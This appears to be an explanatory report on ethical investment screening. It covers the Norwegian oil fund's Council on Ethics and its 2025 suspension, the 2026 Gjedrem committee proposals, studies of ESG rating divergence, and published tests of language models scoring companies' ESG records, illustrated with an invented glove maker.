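The Council explains that the media often don't report bad working conditions where they are common and socially accepted, so more local newspapers would not necessarily help. A journalist may write about a locked office full of passports, as in the invented case of Lorrin Gloves, but perhaps not about a 14-hour day that every factory in the district requires. The Council therefore investigates several companies in the same industry or country together, which lets it compare them.

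Visits can also clear a company. The Council has begun using inspections and interviews to examine every shoe manufacturer that the fund owns in certain high-risk countries. It has finished examining a few and found no abuses severe enough for exclusion. A model that scored companies by country and industry would still have flagged these manufacturers.

The Council cannot commission visits in the Gulf states for security reasons, so it relies on media reports and on non-governmental organisations that it considers credible. In 2025 it used such sources to examine delivery platforms whose couriers come from some of the poorest countries in Asia and Africa. Many couriers had paid high recruitment fees and no longer held their identity documents. They wore the platforms' uniforms, but staffing agencies had hired them, so the platforms were not formally their employers. The case raises almost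 the same question that Lorrin raised when a recruitment agency held the passports, and the Council had to answer it mostly from published text.

The Gulf cases would therefore give the fairest comparison between a model and the Council, since both would be reading much the same material. The Council would also have its correspondence with the companies and its judgement of which organisations to believe. But it often cannot investigate on site where conditions are worst, so people have the least advantage over a model in some of the cases that matter most.

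The Council expects AI to make information easier to gather and easier to manipulate. A factory owner could publish hundreds of AI-generated articles in the local language about how contented the workers are. A model that relied on the number of articles would then assess working conditions less accurately than an inspector who spent one afternoon in the workers' dormitory.

### Which tasks a model could take over

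A model could do much of the searching, the first of the five tasks that lead from an article to a sale. The Council has nine staff for 395 cases, about 44 each, and admits that its news coverage is weak in emerging markets. Norges Bank promised in August 2025 to share its new AI-based monitoring tools with the Council, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny*. A model could also summarise the files, as long as somebody opens the original documents before the Council relies on a summary.

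Classification is harder to divide between a model and people. A model can identify a cigarette maker, but a nuclear weapon consists of hundreds of specially made components, and in 2017 the Council hired an expert to advise on which of them were "key". For the conduct-based criteria, a model could check whether a company's connection to a violation is ongoing. It could go through a UN list, find the date of each company's last known delivery, and attach the document that proves it, so that a member of staff could check each answer in minutes. Judging whether a connection is close is different, because the answer depends on how serious the violation is.

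The Council should continue to judge how serious a breach is. A model could draft the cases for and against exclusion, and might do it well. But the guidelines deliberately leave the weighing to the Council's discretion, and a company that disputes a draft needs to reach somebody who can change their mind and answer for the result. The same applies even more strongly to the decision to sell, which was already divided between two institutions so that neither could exclude a company alone under most of the criteria.

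The biggest difference between the Council and a model reading the web is that the Council produces new evidence, which none of the five tasks includes. A model could suggest which factories to visit and draft the questions, but a person still has to go there and talk to the workers without the manager present.

### The suspension of November 2025

The US State Department said it was very concerned about the Caterpillar decision. In October, Stoltenberg told the Norwegian parliament that the ethical framework needed a review. He argued that the Council might recommend selling shares in some of the world's largest companies, and that a fund without them would no longer be a broad global index fund. On 4 November, parliament voted to suspend new exclusions. Four parties supported the government's proposal after a very quick process, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte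 etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Cecilie Hellestveit, the Council's specialist in the law of war, resigned.

The interim guidelines of 7 November kept the old criteria, but in new cases the Council now gives Norges Bank information instead of advice. The Council says it applies the same threshold as before. Outsiders can't check this, because the Council no longer publishes its assessments. It had made 19 recommendations in 2025, and Norges Bank has published its decisions on eight of them. The recommendations still undecided on 7 November became information for the bank.

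### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

On 15 October 2026 a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11. The committee recommends ending the suspension. Under its proposals, Norges Bank alone would choose the measure, and would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The NHH Bulletin's summary does not list AI among the main proposals.

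The bulletin also reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would remain public. Tollersrud adds that the Council's advice to the bank would not be public. Outsiders would then learn why the bank excluded a company, but not about the cases they would most want to see, where the bank kept a company despite the Council's warning.

The proposal on nuclear weapons caused the most heated argument. The fund would still exclude makers of nuclear weapons, unless their home country is both allied with Norway and a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the United States, Britain and France are. The fund currently cannot invest in fourteen defence companies, together worth about $1 trillion, because they make components of nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban*.

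Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, calls the present rule a paradox because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but its pension fund cannot own the companies that make the deterrent credible. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party finds it meaningless that the fund cannot invest in companies from which Norway buys its own defence equipment. The Norwegian Red Cross answers that investing in such weapons signals to the world that they are acceptable. The Church of Norway had already objected that buying from a company and owning it are different, because an owner shares responsibility for everything the company does and profits from all of it.

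The church's distinction is a good reply to Limi, since a customer who buys a frigate does not share in the profits from warheads. It is a weaker reply to Stoltenberg, who argues that Norway depends on the warheads themselves. His argument gives people who think nuclear deterrence is defensible some reason to accept his conclusion, but gives none to those who think these weapons can never be used humanely. More research into the companies would not settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the companies make.

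The change in who decides was also criticized. Martin Sandbu, a commentator at the Financial Times, said that weakening the Council invites political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on Norway. Gjedrem argues that the fund has never been a tool of influence and should not become one, and that criticism of states belongs in diplomatic channels. Each side thinks its own arrangement would keep politics out. Sandbu seems to have the stronger argument on this point, since a bank that chooses the measure without published advice has less to cite in its defense when a foreign government complains.

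The government has not committed to any of the proposals. Stoltenberg promised a broad debate and said the government would reach its conclusions only after a public consultation (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd*). Parliament will then have to decide, and the interim guidelines apply until it does.

### The same company on different dates

An American shipyard has kept building the same submarines, which can carry nuclear missiles, while the fund's rules on owning such companies have changed. In 2020 the fund could own the shipyard because the Council did not think that making a delivery system was sufficient grounds for exclusion. A 2021 revision of the guidelines made it grounds for exclusion. Since November 2025 the Council can report such a shipyard to Norges Bank but cannot recommend excluding it. If parliament adopts the committee's exception, the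 fund will presumably be able to own the shipyard again.

Changes to separate rules can also interact. The Council never excluded a company for selling weapons to Israel because, it explains, the relevant companies were already out of the fund for their work on nuclear weapons. The committee would let many such companies back in. It would also delete the criterion that requires the Council to assess how a warring state uses the weapons it buys. A company could then return to the fund without the Council ever having assessed its arms sales under that criterion. A screen that updated only the nuclear rule would misjudge this company because it would still apply the deleted criterion.

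The basis for the rules may also change. In 2021 the authorities decided that the fund's criteria should be independent and not follow directly from the UN and OECD standards for responsible business. Stoltenberg has since told the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) that the framework from 2027 will be based on those standards, according to LO's *Responsible asset management* (2026).

A language model was trained on text written under several of these sets of rules. If it is asked only whether the oil fund may own a company, it could give an answer that was right in 2022, with good reasons taken from a recommendation of that year. The investor should put the full text of the current rules in the instructions, store their date with every verdict, and screen the affected companies again whenever the rules change. Otherwise, when the verdict on the shipyard changes, nobody will know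 whether the rules changed or the model made a mistake.

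## Why ESG raters disagree about the same company

Several firms give ESG ratings to the same companies every year, and their scores often differ widely, a problem known as rating divergence. The main studies of it cover ratings from before investors used language models, but a model that assesses a company faces the same choices as a human analyst and can go wrong on the same ones.

### How far apart the ratings are

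*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six well-known raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. It used their 2014 ratings of the 924 companies that all six covered. The table shows the correlation between each pair of raters, taken from an earlier version of the paper (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020). A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly, while 0 means that one rater's scores don't help predict the other's.

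| | Sustainalytics | Moody's | S&P | Refinitiv | MSCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLD | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Sustainalytics | | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Moody's | | | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| S&P | | | | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Refinitiv | | | | | 0.38 |

ESG ratings from different raters have an average correlation of 0.54. Credit ratings, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at about 0.99. Even the ESG ratings from KLD and MSCI correlate at only 0.53, although MSCI has owned KLD since 2010.

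An investor who excluded the worst-rated fifth of these companies would drop about 184 of them using any of the six raters. Only 23 companies were in the bottom fifth for all six, so most of the exclusion list would depend on which rater the investor chose.

Three of the 25 companies that the raters disagreed about most were the cigarette makers Philip Morris International, Altria and Japan Tobacco. The raters must all have known what these companies sell, so they probably disagreed about how far good scores in other areas make up for it, a question that a product-based criterion avoids.

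### A rating as a weighted sum

The raters build their scores from different material. Refinitiv supplied 282 separate indicators and Moody's only 38, and the six together used 709. Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and labour practices, and kept indicators that only one rater used apart. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and then looked for the weights that best reproduced the rater's published rating:

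R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Here R is the company's rating, each C is its score in one category, and each w is the weight the rater gives to that category. The raters' own formulas are more complicated, but this weighted sum accounted for most of the variation in their ratings, ranging from 79% for MSCI to 99% for KLD.

ESG raters can rate the same company differently because they include different categories (scope), score the same category differently (measurement), or give the categories different importance (weight).

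Suppose two raters, Alder and Birch, assess Lorrin Gloves, the invented company that keeps its migrant workers' passports in a locked office. Both start with the same method and score each category from 0 to 10. Alder keeps this method, while Birch changes one part of it at a time.

| Birch's method | Labour practices | Water | Third category | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Alder's | 3 × 0.4 | 8 × 0.4 | Lobbying: 5 × 0.2 | 5.4 |
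| New scope | 3 × 0.4 | 8 × 0.4 | Philanthropy: 9 × 0.2 | 6.2 |
| New measurement | 7 × 0.4 | 8 × 0.4 | Philanthropy: 9 × 0.2 | 7.8 |
| New weights | 7 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.5 | Philanthropy: 9 × 0.2 | 7.9 |

Birch first scores philanthropy instead of lobbying. Lorrin pays for the town's clinic, so its rating rises by 0.8. Birch then stops measuring labour practices by complaints and court cases, as Alder does, and uses staff turnover instead. Lorrin's turnover is very low because it holds the workers' passports, so its labour score goes from 3 to 7 and its rating rises by another 1.6. Finally, Birch gives water more weight than labour, which adds only 0.1.

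Alder's and Birch's ratings of Lorrin differ by 2.5 points, mostly because of differences in measurement. An investor that requires a rating of at least 6 would reject Lorrin using Alder's rating but keep it using Birch's. The abuse itself also helped raise Birch's rating, although every figure behind that rating is accurate.

Changing the weights had little effect because by then Birch scored labour and water almost the same. If it had still given labour a 3, the same change would have added 0.5.

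### What the raters actually disagreed about

Berg and colleagues broke down the differences between real raters in a similar way. They attributed to scope the part that comes from categories only one of the two raters covers. To isolate measurement, they recalculated both ratings on the shared categories with one set of weights, so that any remaining difference had to come from the scores. They attributed the rest of the divergence to weight. Averaged over all 15 pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%.

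The causes of disagreement vary considerably between pairs of raters. Measurement contributed 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv, which largely agreed on what ESG covers but disagreed on how companies were doing. Between KLD and MSCI, measurement contributed 17% and scope 81%, probably because the two share an owner and much of their data. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement overall, but weight was minor under both methods. Measurement was still the largest source of disagreement in 2017, the latest year the study covers.

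Differences in weights contribute little to the disagreement, even though the raters have very different priorities. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. This is probably because, as in the Lorrin example, weights have little effect on the overall rating when a rater gives a company similar scores in most categories.

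For an investor with ethical criteria, some of the individual weights are more troubling than the average. Human rights had an estimated weight of zero at Moody's and S&P, and MSCI had no indicator in that category. Only three of the six raters had a separate category for child labour, and its highest weight was 0.046, compared with 0.388 for corruption at MSCI. Some of this information may be counted under labour practices or supply chains, but a fund whose mandate forbids child labour would still learn very little about it from any of these ratings. A weighted sum also lets a company offset locking away its workers' passports by providing a clinic, which a conduct-based criterion is meant to prevent.

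### The rater effect

Some measurement disagreements are hard to excuse. The raters' scores on whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board correlated at only 0.59, although this is a matter of public record. In the earlier version, Berg and colleagues report correlations of 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. On lobbying and the rights of indigenous peoples, some pairs of raters had negative correlations, so a company that scored well with one rater tended to score badly with the other.

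Berg and colleagues found that part of the disagreement follows a pattern, which they call the rater effect. A company that gets a high score from a rater in one category is more likely to get high scores from that rater in the others. This is a form of the halo effect, in which a good general impression influences each separate judgement. Because the differences are not all random, an investor can't rely on averaging several ratings to cancel out most of the error.

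They measured the effect of a rater's general view of a company by testing how well it helped predict category scores. The company and the category together predicted 47% of the variation in scores. Adding each rater's general view of each company raised this to 62%. Good management cannot explain the extra 15 percentage points, because the calculation had already accounted for whatever the raters agreed on about a company. The increase reflects individual raters viewing a company more or less favourably than the others do across categories.

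The study suggests two possible causes but does not establish either. Rating agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to categories, so one analyst's opinion of Lorrin would affect all of its scores. An analyst who admired the clinic might take the low staff turnover as a sign of contentment. Some raters also give a poor score for any question a company leaves unanswered, so a company that ignores the questionnaire scores poorly in many categories at once.

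### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019; published in The Accounting Review in 2022) found that the more a company disclosed about its environmental, social and governance record, the more its ratings differed. One would expect more disclosure to bring raters closer together. The study covers 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016 and ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, whose ratings later became Refinitiv's. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Thomson Reuters and MSCI ratings of the same company in the same year were 19.7 points apart on average.

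Disagreement among raters might instead lead companies to disclose more, since a company that divides the raters has a reason to explain itself. To test this, the researchers looked at countries and stock exchanges that made disclosure compulsory. Disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with similar companies elsewhere, which makes it much more likely that disclosure causes the disagreement.

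According to the researchers, raters tend to agree when a company discloses nothing because they use similar rules of thumb. If the issue matters in the company's industry, they all tend to give the company a bad mark. If hardly anyone in the industry reports on the issue, they tend to fill in the industry average. Once a company publishes its injury rate, lost working days and fatal accidents, each rater has to choose which figure to use and decide what counts as good, so their ratings can differ.

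ESG raters can respond differently to the same disclosure. After the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages for 2015, Thomson Reuters raised its environmental rating, MSCI lowered it, and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. In a later summary of the research, Christensen and colleagues add that raters disagree less about a company's efforts, such as whether it has a diversity policy, than about results, such as the share of women it employs. A rater that wants to match its competitors therefore has an incentive to reward policies, even when conditions in a company's factories are bad.

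Disclosure widened disagreement mainly on environmental and social questions. The researchers suggest that investors have largely agreed on what good governance looks like. That is hard to reconcile with *Aggregate Confusion*, where governance scores had the lowest average correlation between raters, 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental scores. Raters may share a general idea of good governance but measure it very differently.

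Raters can therefore agree because none of them knows much. If neither Lorrin nor other glove makers publish anything about their workers, every rater may give Lorrin the industry average. Their ratings would match even though all of them had missed the passports. Raters also disagreed most about the companies with the lowest average ratings, which are the ones a screening investor most needs to judge correctly.

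### Ratings that change after the fact

A rater's scores for the same company and year can also change after they are published. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) found widespread changes to Refinitiv's historical ratings. The paper compared data downloaded in September 2018 with data for the same companies and years downloaded in September 2020, and 87% of the observations had lower scores in the later download, according to Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*. A spokesperson for the provider denied that it had made unannounced, retroactive changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

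*Is History Repeating Itself?* found that companies with higher ESG scores had better stock market returns in the rewritten data, but found no such link in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data could conclude that it would have made money, even though nobody could have followed it at the time because those scores did not yet exist.

A provider may have good reasons to revise an old score, such as correcting an error or adopting a better method, but overwriting the original causes a problem. If Birch raises Lorrin's 2024 rating in 2026 and keeps only the new number, nobody can check later whether an investor who bought the shares in 2024 ignored a warning.

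Christensen and colleagues found that disagreement about a given company grew between 2004 and 2016. Berg (2025), in a short article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects divergence to persist. Investors can't check an ESG rating against a single measurable outcome, as they can check a credit rating against what happened to the loan. Researchers are also still testing how much their results depend on which of a single provider's scores they use. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026), for example, examines whether a link between ESG and financial performance depends on which of MSCI's score fields represents ESG.

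### Error or honest disagreement

Disagreement between raters can be treated as measurement error, with each rating a noisy measure of a company's true ESG performance. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*. Noise in a rating makes its link with stock returns look weaker than it is, so they used the other agencies' ratings to correct for it. This increased the estimated effects of ESG ratings on stock returns by a median factor of 2.1. If the ratings were pure opinion with nothing in common, the correction would have had no shared signal to recover.

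But the method treats anything unique to one rater as noise. If Alder is the only rater that considers passports, the correction discards that information along with Alder's mistakes. This is reasonable for predicting returns, but it is a poor way to find out whether a company does wrong.

The other explanation is that raters differ because people care about different things. *Corporate Actions as Moral Issues* (Iliewa, Kempf and Spalt, 2025) surveyed large numbers of investors and non-investors about what companies do. Respondents were more concerned about the treatment of workers and chief executives' pay than about workforce diversity or fossil energy. Their answers varied a good deal with their moral universalism, the extent to which they care about strangers as much as people close to them. After reading the same file, someone who puts the local community first might forgive Lorrin a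 lot for the clinic, while someone who gives migrants from abroad equal weight probably would not.

Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate, since investors also have different priorities, but they see differences in measurement as a problem if ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check. This is mostly right, but measurement also involves some value judgments. Judging employers by staff turnover rather than complaints implies a view about what workers are owed, even if nobody at Birch is aware of it.

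A practical test is to show each rater the other's evidence. If Birch reads the newspaper article and lowers its labour score, the difference was an error. If Birch accepts the article and still thinks Lorrin is a good company overall, the two raters disagree about values, and more evidence will not settle it. For the scores on whether one person holds both top jobs, the test would presumably remove nearly all the disagreement.

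Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that making all raters use one method would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies would learn to manipulate, and leave nobody with a reason to develop a better one. An investor can instead buy the underlying indicators and apply its own scope and weights. However, raters that agree on scope and weights may still rate the same company differently. When Berg and colleagues imposed a common scope and common weights on the six raters, the average correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.63, after a statistical adjustment.

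### The same three choices in a model

A language model that screens companies has to make these choices too. The prompt can set the scope, but if it asks only for "serious ESG concerns", the model has to choose which issues to include based on its training, and the investor may not find out which ones it chose.

Reading the evidence is measurement. The model decides which documents to rely on and what they show, and it could take Lorrin's low turnover as good news, as Birch did. It also needs a rule for missing information. If the file contains nothing about working conditions, one model may report no concerns and another may call the company high-risk because of its industry. The investor should set this rule in the prompt and require the model to record "no information" as a separate answer, so that an empty file isn't mistaken for a clean record.

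A model may also show something like the rater effect. If it reads a polished sustainability report before the newspaper article, the report could make the manager's excuse about safekeeping sound more convincing. The investor can check for this by having the model assess each criterion in a separate run, using only the relevant documents, and comparing the scores with those from a single run on the whole file. If the scores from the single run are more alike, the model's general impression of the company is probably influencing them. Separate runs would then be a remedy, and much easier to arrange than reorganising a department of analysts.

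A model's default values affect its verdict mainly through the weights it gives the criteria. When the prompt asks for one overall verdict and does not rank the criteria, the model has to decide whether the clinic makes up for the passports. Weighting can matter more here than in ESG ratings, where it contributes 6% of the divergence between raters. Those ratings add up dozens of categories, so one category seldom changes the result. A conduct-based exclusion often depends on a few considerations that point in opposite directions, such as a grave abuse and a quick apology, so the weighting can decide the case.

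A detailed mandate can settle the scope and some of the weights, for instance by specifying that no good deed offsets forced labour, but it cannot specify in advance how to interpret every newspaper article. If models resemble human raters in how they interpret such evidence, better prompts will leave much of the disagreement in place, and the investor will have to examine how the model handles evidence in actual cases.

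Investors could also use Berg and colleagues' method for estimating raters' weights on a language model. They would ask the model for category scores and an overall rating for several hundred companies, then calculate which weights best reproduce the overall ratings. If water had a larger weight than forced labour, the model would not be applying a mandate that puts workers first, even if its written reasons sounded sensible. A poor fit could mean that the model is following a rule that no weighted sum describes well, such as correctly giving the lowest rating to every company with forced labour, whatever its other scores.

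## Language models as raters: vendors, in-house tools and accuracy tests

Norway's oil fund uses a language model to read about companies. Other asset managers have built similar tools to track controversies, the industry's term for reported scandals, and some ESG data vendors use models in their products. Researchers have begun to measure how often such models are right. Their results range from about half the time to more than four-fifths, partly because they set different tasks and define the right answer differently.

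### What investors and vendors do

Funds find AI chatbots "more transparent and cheaper" than commercial services for monitoring ESG risks, according to Responsible Investor's *Investors turning to AI to monitor ESG controversies in-house*. A short summary published by illuminem under the same headline quotes an institutional investor as telling Reuters that chatbots are "clearer and far cheaper than ESG vendors". But the summary refers readers to Responsible Investor for the full article, so the quotation is probably a garbled version of the original, and Reuters may not have been involved. The summary also claims, without giving a source, that in-house tools detect controversies up to 70% faster. A screening model that found only the summary would probably attribute the quotation to Reuters, which would give an analyst one more reason to believe it.

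The lower price is plausible. In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, Kokubu (2026) paid about 15 cents per company to have three recent models score extracts from its reports. At that rate, screening 7,200 companies would cost roughly $1,100. The gain in transparency is less certain. An investor who writes the instructions knows exactly what it asked for, while a vendor may keep its method secret. But a model's explanation of its verdict is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. The investor can at least check whether an article the model cites exists and supports the claim.

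A few companies have publicly described their systems. AllianceBernstein, an American asset manager, has published research on reading ESG news with language models. Acadian, another asset manager, announced a tool in 2023 that reads company reports and predicts how likely businesses are to meet their sustainability targets (Bragg, 2023, *Fund manager leverages ChatGPT tech to measure net zero alignment*). GaiaLens, a vendor, rebuilt its ESG news scores with the technology behind ChatGPT and sells them mainly to smaller managers, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

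Another vendor, Sustain ESG Lab, gives its software a narrower job. Its *ESG Screening and Portfolio Risk Data* explains that agents collect and clean records, many of them from regulators and courts, while published rules determine what counts against a company. The system matches records to companies by identifier rather than by similar names, and it links subsidiaries to their parents. This would help with a company like Lorrin Gloves, the invented firm that locks away its workers' passports, if the factory belonged to a subsidiary with another name, but only after someone had recorded the practice.

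Sustainable Investor's *AI in SI* argues that AI is turning controversy detection into a commodity, which threatens the vendors' business. If the vendors respond by using models too, an investor who replaces a vendor with a chatbot may only be replacing one model's assessment with another's. An investor who buys from two vendors to get a second opinion might receive two assessments from the same model.

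### Sorting the news

*Optimizing Large Language Models for Sustainable Investors* (Chin, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a study from AllianceBernstein, tested whether it helps to fine-tune a model, that is, to train a finished model further on examples of one task. The researchers collected 120,520 articles about companies in the S&P 500 share index. Experts labelled about 5,250 of them by whether the article dealt with an ESG topic, whether it concerned the company the news supplier had linked it to, and whether the news was good or bad for that company. The researchers used about 4,200 of the labelled articles for training and 525 for the test.

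Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 67% to 80% in judging whether an article dealt with ESG. GPT-4, a much larger model that the researchers did not fine-tune, scored 74%. These figures overstate the models' skill because the experts had answered "no" for 348 of the 525 articles, so a program that always said "no" would have scored 66%, almost as high as the untuned Llama. For the articles that did deal with ESG, the tuned model had an F1 score of 0.65, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of relevant articles it finds. If the two shares were equal, the model would have missed about one relevant article in three, and about one flag in three would have been wrong.

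Accuracy fell when the article also had to concern the named company. The tuned model then scored 75% and GPT-4 73%, while always answering "no" would have scored 69%. When Chin and colleagues removed the articles that experts had judged irrelevant to the named company, the tuned model's accuracy rose to 83%. Many of its errors therefore came from real ESG stories that had little to do with that company. For example, an article about locked-up passports at a neighbouring factory might mention Lorrin only as the largest employer in town, and a model could flag Lorrin for it.

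The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher, but the case for fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact scores. A fund could fine-tune a model on a few thousand articles that its own experts had labelled under its mandate, and the model would learn how they apply the criteria. It would also learn their blind spots, so if the experts had always ignored recruitment fees, the model probably would too. The prompt also needs testing, because adding four worked examples to it cut the tuned model's accuracy from 80% to 58%.

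*Aligning ESG Controversy Data with International Guidelines through Semi-Automatic Ontology Construction* (2025) describes a different approach, in which models look for passages that match written patterns of violation. Each pattern belongs to a principle of the UN Global Compact, a set of standards for responsible business. This makes a flag easier to dispute, because a reader can see which passage triggered it and which principle it falls under.

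Accuracy becomes even harder to interpret when breaches are rare. Suppose that 70 of a fund's 7,000 companies seriously breach its criteria, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of the offenders and 80% of the others. It flags 56 of the 70 offenders, but it also wrongly flags 1,386 other companies, so only about one flag in 26 is right. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. An investor comparing two tools should ask for the number of missed offenders and the number of false flags separately.

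### Reading company reports

Lee and Kim (2026), in *ESGPT*, ran a much broader test of 35 models, using 9,514 items that people had labelled or reviewed, drawn from company reports, news and other sources. They also fine-tuned a small model, ESGPT, on 30,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ESGPT and two of the larger models.

| Task | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ESGPT |
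|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text about ESG? | 79.1 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| Which ESG topic is it about? | 49.9 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| Does it contain a commitment, and of what kind? | 67.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| What impact does it describe? | 62.6 | 71.1 | 65.9 |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | 45.5 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions on ESG standards | 72.9 | 67.7 | 63.8 |
| Average | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

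GPT-5.1 did best on the multiple-choice questions and worst at judging whether evidence supports a claim, a skill that matters much more in ethical screening.

Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible, however. One item asked how severe the ESG impact was when an investment company bought a maker of recyclable food packaging. The official answer was "high", while GPT-5.1 answered "low". A reasonable person could agree with GPT-5.1, because a change of owner does not by itself increase recycling. Another item asked whether a paragraph "concerns climate commitments and actions". The paragraph quoted a UN report on what the world must do to limit warming. Lee and Kim show the answers of five models, and all five said yes. The official answer was no, because the company itself had made no commitment. The errors are partly due to the prompt, which did not mention the company's own commitments.

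Some of ESGPT's lead probably comes from having learned the labellers' conventions. Its training data included none of the test items, but it did include translated French and Japanese parts of several of the same collections. Learning conventions can be an advantage for an investor, since a mandate also contains conventions that a general model cannot infer.

The test's settings also seem to have mattered a lot. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, got 65% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 5% of the questions about evidence, far worse than guessing. The researchers allowed the models they ran themselves, including this one, 1,024 tokens for a multiple-choice answer but only 256 for a classification. The model probably ran out of tokens before it answered, and the scoring counted a missing answer as wrong. An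 investor who set the limit too low could reject a capable model, or take a missing answer to mean that the model had found no problems.

*The AI Annotator* (2025) had three models from 2024 score the sustainability reports of European football clubs and compared their scores with those of human experts. GPT-4o, the most accurate, gave the right score 56% of the time. It invented information or broke the scoring instructions in 16% of cases. When the researchers made it check its own answers, that share fell to 10%, but accuracy rose only to 58%. Most of its errors must therefore have come from how it judged the evidence, not from invented facts. All three models also did worse on reports in languages other than English, which is a concern for a screen that relies on local newspapers, although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

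When a model invents something, the invention can look well sourced to an analyst who doesn't open the company's report. In *ESGLens*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked a model for a company's energy consumption and required a page number for each item. Eight of the ten items it returned were in the company's report. The other two were near copies of the formatting examples in the prompt, with new page numbers. Developers can test for such errors with *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of answers about ESG reports in which people marked what the text supports and what the model made up.

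Staff could save a lot of work by reviewing only the verdicts a model is unsure about, but the evidence on whether this works comes from older models and is discouraging. In *The AI Annotator*, GPT-4o was more accurate when it reported more confidence, but Llama 3 and Qwen 2 were least accurate when they reported the most confidence. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Systematic Reviews* (Shah, Mehendale and Kanthi, 2024), GPT-4o classified research papers on ESG and returns with an average confidence of 0.94 when it was right and 0.92 when it was wrong.

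### Newer models

Kokubu tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all models from the spring of 2026. Kokubu gave each model 20 to 30 passages from the reports of ten Japanese companies and had it score every company from 1 to 5 on how explicit its emission targets were, how well it tracked progress, and how closely it followed external standards. Only GPT-5.5 ran with extended reasoning.

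In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.5 gave the same score as the other model 64% of the time and differed by two points only 2% of the time. The four models also ranked the companies similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. They agreed less on how strictly to score, and DeepSeek's scores were about 0.4 points higher than the others'. This difference could matter to an investor with a fixed cut-off, since a company that narrowly fails under one model could pass under another. Extended reasoning made little visible difference, although GPT-5.5 cost more than five times as much as the other three models combined. Testing whether reasoning helps would require comparing GPT-5.5 with and without it.

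Human raters agree less than this, but the comparison favors the models. Kokubu mostly asked whether certain things appeared in the text, and gave all four models the same passages, so they did not have to find the evidence themselves, which a real screen requires.

### Reports written for machines

Toyota received a perfect 5 in Kokubu's study. Kokubu also reports a small spread between the models' scores for Toyota, which is impossible if every score was 5, so one of the figures must be wrong. A perfect score means that Toyota's reports contained explicit targets, progress data and references to the right standards, not that its emissions fell. Kokubu accepts this limit and notes that no amount of reasoning lets a model audit a company without outside data. He recommends sending a company to human reviewers when the models' scores for it differ. This is sensible, but it will not catch a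 company whose report gets high scores from every model.

Companies have good reasons to write such reports, and there is evidence that they adapt to machine readers. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial texts, which investors' software could use to score a filing's tone. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with many machine readers then used fewer of those words. The 2020 working paper compared these words with ones that count as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Companies avoided the machine-scored words more, which a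 general wish to sound positive would not explain. The effect was stronger among companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance.

This research concerns financial filings and mostly involves software simpler than today's models. Deleting the word "violation" is unlikely to fool a modern model that understands the rest of the sentence, but a better euphemism can mislead it. For example, Lorrin could write in its next report that it "offers international colleagues secure storage for personal documents", which is true in a way and would fit well under employee welfare.

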